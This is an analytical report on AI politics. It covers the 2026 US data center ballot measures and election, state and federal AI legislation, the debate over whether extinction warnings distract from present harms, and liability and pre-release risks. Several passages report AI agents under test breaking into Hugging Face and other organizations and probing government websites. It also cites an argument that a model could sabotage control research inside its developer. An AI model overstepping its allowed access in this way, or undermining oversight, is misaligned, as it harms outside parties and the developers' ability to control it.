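Abbott's defeat suggests that changing position late offers limited protection. He predicted in 2025 that Texas would be the center of AI development, but ordered his pause on permits in August 2026. Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only". Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found Texas still issuing some permits after the announcement, which led the state to shut down its automatic permit system.

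A longer pause in Texas would matter nationally. SemiAnalysis expected the state to supply 41 percent of new US data center capacity in 2028. Curi estimates that nearly two-thirds of the country's 2028 capacity could face delays if Ohio, Georgia and Arizona also imposed restrictions. But Curi adds that most political analysts did not expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

### The 41 ballot measures

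Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures about data centers on 3 November. News reports over the next few days gave very different results. The morning after the vote, Curi reported that about two dozen restrictive measures appeared to have passed. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least 33 places that had voted to keep data centers out. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that opponents of data centers had won all but two of the 41.

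Once all 41 measures were counted, voters had favored limits in 40, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have allowed or supported them. The early report that about two dozen had passed was therefore close to the final count of approved restrictions, and probably left out the 13 rejections.

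| Measures that voters approved | Number | Measures that voters rejected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial bans, mostly on large data centers | 12 | Non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Full bans | 5 | Rezonings for data centers in Wilmington, Ohio | 4 |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Permission to build on a site in Boulder City, Nevada | 1 |
| Zoning where none existed | 2 | Terms for talks with a developer in Ashville, Ohio | 1 |
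| A public vote on large projects | 2 | | |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | | |
| Financial guarantees from developers that receive tax breaks | 1 | | |

The only success for data centers came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a proposed review of large developments. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a count by the firm Rosebud Consulting that matches the Associated Press's figure of 44 restrictions in 45 votes. That count evidently uses a longer list of measures, but Harwood is still the exception.

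Ohio has not banned data center construction statewide, although Talking Points Memo refers to an "outright ban" there. Eleven Ohio communities approved their own bans, eight of them partial. Montminy (2026) explains in *Data Centers on the Ballot* that campaigners proposed a statewide constitutional amendment against data centers above 25 megawatts but missed the July deadline for collecting 413,487 signatures. No state held a statewide vote on the subject.

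Some local bans passed by large majorities, with 82 percent of the vote in Alhambra, California, and 77 percent in Edgewater, Florida. But these places were not typical of the country. Ballotpedia found in September that residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot, so most of the votes took place where opponents had already organized.

The measures may also stop less construction than the score suggests. Nine of the 41 were non-binding, and many others apply only to data centers above 25 megawatts or only for a limited time. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that state law often protects projects that already have approval. It adds that owners of existing data centers could benefit, because new limits reduce competition and may let them charge higher rents. A Washington Post editorial quoted in The Week's *Data centers* (2026) concluded that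 voters were "demanding better terms" and had not rejected data centers altogether. That conclusion fits the financial guarantees in Perry, Ohio, better than the five full bans.

### Whether data centers decided the election

The usual evidence that they did is the NBC exit poll, in which 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" and 33 percent "major". But voters answering that question did not have to choose between issues. When NBC asked voters in October to choose the most important issue facing the country, 3 percent chose AI data centers. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters made AI their first choice, compared with 29 percent for the cost of living.

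Voters had many reasons besides AI to reject Republicans. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on President Trump and reports that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Most voters thought that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was a mistake. Another CBS exit poll analysis, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), finds that most Republican voters opposed a data center in their community but voted Republican anyway.

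Data centers could still have contributed through concern about the cost of living, as Christian Britschgi argues in Reason, a magazine that supports data centers. Many voters blame data centers for higher electricity prices, so some who named prices as their top concern may have had them partly in mind, though no exit poll measured how many.

Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo offer more direct evidence. In their August survey, 48 percent of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for a Democrat for the House, and 25 percent for a Republican. The association remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But it is still a correlation. Trump had loudly praised data centers all year, so some people may have come to oppose data centers because they had turned against him. The survey also recorded intentions three months before the vote.

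Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and it counted 13 of the first 15 House Republican incumbents to lose as AI "boosters". Unless few of the surviving Republicans were boosters, this isn't strong evidence that voters punished them for it. Republicans in Congress on average leaned that way on data centers, so many of the defeated Republicans would have been boosters even if voters had ignored the issue. Newsweek also published its analysis the day after the vote, when Republican losses were still being counted.

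In southern New Jersey, the Republican Jeff Van Drew won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026. He had supported an unpopular data center in Vineland, accepted donations from its investors and then withdrawn his support. Democrats also won the local races for sheriff and county commissioner. However, the Democrats' House campaign committee had put $1.5 million into the district, and the whole country had shifted toward them. Comparing the swing against him with the swing in similar districts that had no data center dispute would show how much the dispute hurt him.

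However, Reason cites an analysis posted on X in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Britschgi suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult districts were more willing to run such ads.

In California, a proposed one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth appeared to be failing in early returns. This suggests anger at technology companies did not extend to every measure aimed at their owners. However, the tax would have applied to billionaires in all industries, and Democratic governor Gavin Newsom opposed it.

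Some Republicans probably lost votes over data centers, especially where there was a local project or a tax break to blame. The evidence here does not show that data centers gave Democrats control of Congress. Keith Durkin, a professor whose polling institute found that 55 percent of Ohioans opposed a data center in their community, likewise cautioned against attributing the Senate result directly to the issue.

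Politicians may still act on the simpler story. Abbott and Shapiro changed their policies before anyone had voted, and 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger rules or restrictions on data centers, according to KSL. Even Trump shifted slightly, calling on AI companies days before the election to pay a "dividend" to communities that accept a data center.

### What legislatures took up

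Politicians responded to some complaints about AI more than others. In 2025, legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills, and 38 states adopted about 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. That total includes resolutions and study committees as well as binding rules, so the subjects of the measures are more informative than their number.

| Complaint | Congress | States and local governments |
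|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Take It Down Act, 2025 | 47 states had a law against some kind of deepfake by mid-2025 |
| Chatbots and children | Proposed ban on AI companions for minors | Companion chatbot laws in New York and California |
| Data centers | No limits on construction | More than 500 local restrictions; governors' pauses in New York and Texas; a 2026 Florida law to protect electricity customers |
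| Unfair automated decisions | No general law | Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 and postponed it in 2025 |
| Creative work used for training | No duty to ask or pay | Protection for performers' voices and likenesses, as in Tennessee |
| Job losses | Proposed duty to report layoffs caused by AI | New York asks employers planning mass layoffs whether automation is a cause |
| Dangers from frontier models | No general law | Safety and disclosure laws in California and New York |

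Officials have acted most on protecting children and restricting data centers, for different reasons. Voting against sexual deepfakes was politically safe. Data centers have defenders, including construction unions and counties that need the tax revenue, so officials restricted the centers only after opponents had organized enough people to threaten the officials' jobs.

Workers and artists have obtained much less. Legislators have mostly responded to the widespread fear of job losses by proposing to collect information. A ban on replacing employees with software would be costly and hard to define. Artists have the added problem that copyright is federal law, so a state can't on its own require a company to pay for training data.

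The table shows only part of the 2026 election's first effects, since most winners take office in January 2027. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked incoming members to make AI regulation a priority and to call company heads to testify. Lawmakers were drafting bills by December. Local votes also continued, with two data center bond measures due in Clarksville, Arkansas, on 1 December and a proposed ban in Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December.

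Companies changed their approach too. Google said it would stop asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Amazon promised cleaner backup generators and more information about its water use. OpenAI began calling its data centers "compute campuses".

### AI agents as a separate cause

In the summer of 2026, security breaches by AI agents gave governments another reason to act. In mid-July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after more incidents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

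These incidents came too late to have caused the earlier measures. The Take It Down Act, the New York and California chatbot laws, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote all date from 2025. Hundreds of local data center bans also came before the incidents, and New York's governor announced her pause two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Other measures address the agents' behavior rather than the complaints raised at town meetings. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Axios reported in September 2026 that the FTC's investigation of AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

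After July the two causes became harder to separate. In his victory speech, Ossoff attacked technology executives for building themselves bunkers while warning that AI might cause human extinction. In November, several advocacy groups sued leading AI companies in a California court to stop them from releasing new models, citing catastrophic risks. A broad AI bill introduced in 2027 might be partly a response to the agent incidents, the election or both. Its contents would be better evidence of its origins than its timing. Limits on water use would suggest that the local protests influenced it, and rules on containing agents during tests would suggest that the incidents did.

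### The EU and the UK

The EU has followed similar priorities without a comparable election. Its Omnibus law banned nudify apps and postponed the rules for automated decisions. But the European Commission had written most of the AI Act's categories before the public knew about chatbots, so European campaigners were mostly trying to strengthen or defend an existing law.

British ministers have faced less risk from refusing demands for AI rules. In 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly backed musicians and writers who wanted AI companies to disclose the works they train on. The government passed its data law without a disclosure requirement and promised reports on the subject instead. In its September 2026 update on AI, it listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

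British residents also have less power over data centers, because a minister can overrule a local council. The council at Abbots Langley, north of London, refused a data center on protected land, but the minister responsible for planning approved it in May 2025. Residents could not vote her out at a local election, and the next general election is not due until 2029.

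## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Extinction came last among the dangers Americans rated in October 2026, but critics have argued since 2023 that warnings about it draw attention and resources away from people whom AI is already hurting. Experiments have found little sign that these warnings make the public care less about present harms. Researchers know much less about how the warnings affect lawmakers and funders, or how much AI companies benefit from them.

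### The open letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on this quickly. The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. Some early ones were fake, including that of China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

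The letter raised nearer-term concerns, such as machines flooding the public with propaganda and taking over people's jobs, as well as the prospect of humans losing control of their civilization. Its proposals included independent audits, watermarks on AI-generated media and legal liability for harm. It cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of large language models.

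All four rejected the letter. In DAIR (2023), a statement that Gebru's research institute published on 31 March, they supported watermarks but accused the signatories of spreading fear and hype about imaginary "digital minds". They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing, such as the exploitation of workers, theft of data, spread of synthetic media and concentration of power in a few companies. This was an overstatement, since the letter mentioned propaganda and jobs. Their stronger objection was that if people talk about AI as an independent mind, they may blame the machine for harms caused by the company that built it. The four wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

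They also objected to the institute's longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* notes that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. The foundation gave about €3.5 million in 2021.

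The dispute grew in May, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak about its dangers. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, urged people to focus on today's problems instead of "sci-fi". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence warning about extinction. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories, and Goudarzi (2023) reports that more than 350 others had signed when the statement was released. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organizers acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and said that people found it hard to speak openly about the most severe ones.

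The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questioned whether the signatories were sincere. The critics argued that company heads who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centers at once. But a company head could believe in the danger and still think that stopping alone would only help a rival. The pause letter had asked all the laboratories to stop together.

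In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) summarizes the editorial's two main complaints. The editors thought that doomsday talk weakened calls for regulation by encouraging countries to race each other and companies to invest. They also thought it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

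### The distraction argument and its versions

In general form, the distraction argument runs as follows:

1. The public, lawmakers and funders have limited attention, time and money for AI.
2. Warnings about extinction use up some of that attention, time and money.
3. Without the warnings, present harms would have received what the warnings used up.
4. Therefore, the warnings leave present harms with less than they would otherwise get.

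The main dispute is over premise 3. Warnings about extinction might take attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or they might make people more interested in all of AI's dangers. In either case, present harms would get no less attention, even though attention is limited.

The conclusion also does not by itself support the advice in Nature's title. Someone could agree that extinction warnings draw some attention away from present harms and still think the warnings are worth giving.

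Critics make three different claims under the heading of distraction, and each needs different evidence.

| Version | Claim | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, deepfakes or jobs | Survey experiments, web searches, press coverage |
| Money and legislative time | Funders and lawmakers neglect present harms in favor of future ones | Grants, laws, the agendas of official meetings |
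| Company interests | Companies gain from talk of distant dangers because fixing current products would cost more | What companies lobby for and against |

In a 2023 essay for the magazine Undark, the law professor Ryan Calo argued that the extinction statement would benefit the AI industry, though he believed most of its signatories were sincere. Reducing bias, surveillance and energy use takes staff and money, but he expected the response to extinction risk to consist of vague reports, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories, which would cost far less. The warning also works as advertising, because a technology that could end humanity sounds too important for any business or government to ignore.

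Calo also answered the common objection that society can deal with both kinds of risk. He wrote that it can in theory, but that money and attention are finite in practice, and that even the statement's signatories had called extinction a "priority".

### Experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not quietly change them to fit the results.

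One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures:

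- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome, or to be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In February 2024, researchers asked 3,000 Americans about capability only. They realized that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how serious it would be. In May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about likelihood and impact separately, and in June they asked 4,800 Americans about capability, likelihood and impact.

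The table shows by how many points the extinction headlines raised or lowered the average rating. The adjusted P-value indicates how easily chance could produce a result at least that large, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
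| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
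| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, as expected. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms would have fallen. All but one of those ratings rose slightly, although only the February increase was statistically significant.

The exception came in May, when the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. We would expect such a fall if the distraction argument were right, since a biased hiring tool may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The fall did not recur in June. Hoes and Gilardi's figures for June imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely but a small one is possible. Unlike the May experiment, the June one included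 no Britons, and participants rated every statement instead of one from each category.

Whichever headlines they read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they were thinking of literal extinction. The impact question may therefore have measured something vaguer than the number of lives at stake.

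The experiments address less of the dispute than the article's title suggests. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the public has heard warnings about extinction for years. Participants could also rate every risk highly, but a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes drew a modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The article's text gives no figure for how much, if at all, headlines about immediate harms reduced concern about extinction.

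Extinction may also draw less public attention than other concerns about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test does not rule out an effect on press coverage, since newspapers can give a lot of space to a message that fails to mobilize people.

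### Web searches and opinion pages

Grunewald, an AI governance researcher whose 2023 analysis Swoboda and colleagues cite, used Google search data to test whether extinction warnings had pushed present harms out of public debate. After the spring of 2023, search interest in most critics who focus on present harms, and in the organizations they work for, held steady or rose. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose.

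Those increases could reflect growing interest in AI as a whole, so Grunewald used a statistical model to try to account for it. Most of the estimated effects of searches about extinction were too small to distinguish from zero. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation) in searches about extinction was associated with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased software. It was also associated with falls of 0.3 in searches for "copyright" and 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics".

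Grunewald considered these results weak evidence. People search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI, and the model assumed that nothing else affected both kinds of search. He also disclosed that his work was closer to the side concerned with extinction.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 318 opinion articles mentioning AI that leading Swedish newspapers published between January 2000 and October 2023, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics classified each article by whether its core argument concerned a concrete short-term risk, a hypothetical or existential long-term risk, or no risk.

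| Main affiliation of writers | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and universities jointly | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politics | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 31 | 32 |

In Swedish newspapers, articles about short-term risks increased much more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term risks. No politician or computer scientist in the sample wrote an article about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 that appeared. Talk of extinction in Sweden therefore came from a few academics and did not stop newspapers from printing more about present harms.

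The sample is small, and opinion articles are only part of what newspapers print. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the articles, including one whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Her colleagues classified both.

### Grants, laws and summits

The experiments and search data concern the general public, but Buolamwini's version of the argument is about institutions. She warned in October 2023 that prioritizing hypothetical harms over existing ones redirects money and legislative attention.

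Early funding records do not show talk of extinction distracting from present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. The foundation also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

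A few grants can't settle the question, especially as foundations often plan them months ahead. They make an immediate collapse in funding implausible but are little help in judging whether a slower shift is under way. They also don't show what donors who pay for work on extinction would otherwise have supported. Many of those donors look for the largest possible dangers, so their next choice might have been pandemics rather than algorithmic bias.

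The critics' best evidence is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organizers replied that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle problems such as misinformation and discrimination. This division of labor is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but governments and the press still gave the summit far more attention than a routine meeting on discrimination would get.

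By contrast, President Biden's executive order on AI, issued just before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. Most later US AI laws also dealt with present harms. Congress acted on sexual deepfakes but had passed no general law on frontier models by the end of 2026.

Swoboda and colleagues point to the example of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He justified the veto partly by arguing that the bill overlooked dangers from smaller, specialized models, a point similar to the distraction argument.

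Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. As they reconstruct it, the argument is that such talk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more power, leads companies to steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each of these four effects, they ask whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

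They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data could make a current model fairer but might do little to keep a more advanced one under control. A regulator with limited staff would have to decide how much effort to put into each goal.

The paper's conclusion depends partly on hand-picked examples and partly on Grunewald's indicators, which are individually weak. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but it is harder to test the distraction argument's claim that they would have done more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

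The critics' best reply to the figures on searches, newspapers and grants is that interest grew in almost everything to do with AI after ChatGPT's release, so work on present harms could have gained attention and money while still getting less than it would have otherwise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, finds that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether it happens in agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. For example, the few officials who choose the subjects for a summit could neglect discrimination even if the public cared about it as much as ever.

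Researchers could test this reply by following the same legislative committees, regulators and foundations from 2021 onward and recording how many hearings, staff and grants each devoted to present harms. They could then compare those that took up extinction in 2023 with those that did not. If hearings on discrimination fell only in the committees that took up extinction, that would be much better evidence of distraction than anything the critics have offered so far.

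### What companies gain

Calo cited Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who signed the extinction statement but also warned that his company would leave Europe if the EU's rules became too burdensome. A company can therefore endorse concern about a distant catastrophe while resisting regulation of its current products. This supports the suspicion that voicing the concern commits a company to little, but it does not show that the concern weakened any European rule.

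Some companies saw an advantage in the opposite message. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained that speculative predictions could draw attention away from current problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also criticized the focus on extinction. A company's position may depend on which rules it expects to cost it most. Rules for the most capable models would burden a company that builds them, whatever it thinks of the risk of extinction.

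Swoboda and colleagues add that industries threatened with regulation have usually played down the harm they do, as tobacco and energy companies did. They also mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. If OpenAI wanted regulators to worry about dangerous AI, it would have had little reason to stop employees from raising that worry.

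Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, after ChatGPT was released and while warnings of extinction were spreading. ChatGPT's popularity is a simpler explanation for the rise than the idea that the warnings served as advertising. Investors could see that the product had millions of users and did not need the warnings to persuade them.

Companies' political spending since 2025 is harder to reconcile with Calo's account. Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, campaigned against Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on frontier models. If companies expected concern about catastrophic risk to produce only harmless rules, they would have had little reason to spend money against a politician who wrote such rules. Anthropic funded the other side, so the companies' interests also differed.

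But Calo was describing the kind of response he expected companies to prefer, and some of what followed fits his description. For example, no one can enforce the White House accord of September 2026 in court. But the frontier model laws in California and New York impose legal duties, and OpenAI's decision that September to pause training its latest models probably cost it money. Companies seem to have tolerated talk of catastrophe more readily than binding rules about it, and they have treated most complaints about present harms the same way.

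### How likely a catastrophe must be

The philosopher Huw Price accused *Nature*'s editors of ignoring a basic rule of risk management. Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He and the historian Matthew Connelly had made the same complaint in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), soon after the editorial appeared.

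Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before the launch that cold weather could damage the seals in the booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests a much stricter limit for a technology that might kill everyone. He uses commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk.

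On this view, people who warn of extinction only need to show that it isn't vanishingly unlikely, while people who want to drop the subject need to be almost certain that it won't happen. Price doubted that Nature's editors had the expertise to be that certain, since leading AI scientists disagreed with one another.

One objection is that the rule would let anyone demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts this objection for tiny probabilities but denies that experts' estimates for AI are tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. But these figures are opinions, not measured frequencies, and researchers who think about AI all day may overrate its power to help or harm.

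Price's rule sets a low bar for investigating a risk, which explains why governments should look into extinction risk. It does not determine how much they should spend on it, which also depends on whether the spending would make any difference. Governments could follow the rule and still spend most of the budget on something else. Laws against deepfakes address a known harm, with victims whom legislators can interview, whereas nobody has yet shown which measures would keep a much more capable system under control.

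Price himself wanted policymakers to treat the two kinds of risk together. Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued in their TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the possibility of doomsday was no reason to stop discussing present harms.

Events have since weakened one of the critics' assumptions. In 2023 Calo saw no obvious path from the language models of the time to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. In July 2026, agents built on language models broke into Hugging Face. They did not come close to causing extinction, but the break-in was an actual failure of containment.

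Grunewald concluded that the debate about distraction draws attention away from the question of how large the risks are. Better data on grants and hearings would show whether work on present harms has lost funding or attention. Whether any loss was worth accepting would still depend on the odds of catastrophe, which the two sides disagree about far more than they do about the value of stopping deepfakes or wrongful arrests.

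## Whether rules for present harms also limit longer-term risks

A single rule could reduce both present-day harms and longer-term risks, although participants in the debate about distraction treat them as rivals for attention. Whether it does depends largely on how early it applies. Most of the rules campaigners have won since 2020 apply once a product reaches the public, but some longer-term dangers could arise earlier, inside the company building the model.

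### The case for shared remedies

Seth Baum, who named the "presentists" and "futurists", wanted to reconcile them. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that the more important division is between researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. He thought that persuading more researchers to care about society would help with both current and future systems, and so would technical research and policies that apply to any AI. He added that emphasizing current AI would often help, since policymakers were more interested in it.

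Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar case in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019). Methods for explaining a system's decisions, for example, could help a rejected loan applicant today and an engineer checking a much more capable system later. Governments that learn to supervise current systems would also have experienced staff and working institutions when they faced more dangerous systems.

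A more political version of the argument is that a few firms decide what to build and release, while the people who bear the risks have no say. Someone who thinks chatbots are overrated and someone who expects superhuman AI could therefore both want to restrict those firms. Unreliable software does damage when people give it power over others, and software that is too capable to control might too.

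Rules for present harms are most likely to limit longer-term risks when they address complaints about chatbots and copyright, because those complaints involve companies that build frontier models. OpenAI, for example, is defending lawsuits over users' suicides and its use of newspaper articles, and its agents also broke into Hugging Face. But a tax authority was responsible for the Dutch benefits scandal, and an exam regulator was responsible for the A-level grades. Neither builds frontier models, so restrictions on OpenAI would not have helped the parents in the Dutch case.

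Present harms and longer-term risks may need different remedies even when they come from the same company. For example, paying authors for training data would make a model more expensive but no easier to control.

### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two groups of risk more directly. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superhuman system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot recover from a shock.

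Her example combines manipulation, security failures, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights. It doesn't require any single system to be superhuman or have harmful goals. Each problem makes the others harder to repair. For example, citizens who can't tell real videos from fake ones may not believe official instructions during a cyberattack, and a government that has lost their trust may struggle to restore order.

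If Kasirzadeh is right, laws against deepfakes or intrusive surveillance reduce the risk of catastrophe even if they never mention it. The weakest part of the argument is the step from damage to collapse. Societies have survived propaganda, financial crises and mass unemployment, sometimes by reforming themselves, so harms don't necessarily accumulate. Kasirzadeh describes how a collapse could happen, but estimating how likely it is would require evidence about how the harms interact.

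Her account also implies that legislators would have to deal with slow, diffuse harms they have mostly left alone. Unlike a fake nude, a gradual loss of trust in all recorded evidence has no identifiable victim who could bring a case.

### Dangers that arise before release

In *AI Models Can Be Dangerous before Public Deployment* (2025), the nonprofit METR argues that testing a model just before release is too late for some threats. As soon as a model is trained, thieves could steal it or employees could misuse it. A sufficiently capable model could also act against its developer's wishes while working inside the company, for example by sabotaging research on how to control it.

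The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. A rule that applies only to products on sale would not have covered the agents that broke in. Whether a rule for present harms would also limit a more serious danger of this kind depends on whom it binds, when it applies, and whether it would catch a dangerous model before release.

### Liability for injury

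A plaintiff normally needs an injury before suing for damages, so liability law works mainly by deterrence. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, for example, have given companies a financial reason to improve their safeguards.

Deterrence weakens when the possible damage exceeds what a company owns. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion has a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to pay only $1 billion because it would go bankrupt first. Its owners therefore have little financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on preventing the damage.

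The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts award punitive damages for a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. The Hugging Face break-in could be such a case if a court found it could have gone much worse. However, US courts usually keep punitive damages below ten times the ordinary compensation, which is far too little for Weil's purpose.

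One advantage of liability over product rules is that an outsider hurt during a test can sue even if nobody has bought the model. But if thieves have stolen a model and not yet used it, there may be no injured person who can sue.

### Bans on particular uses

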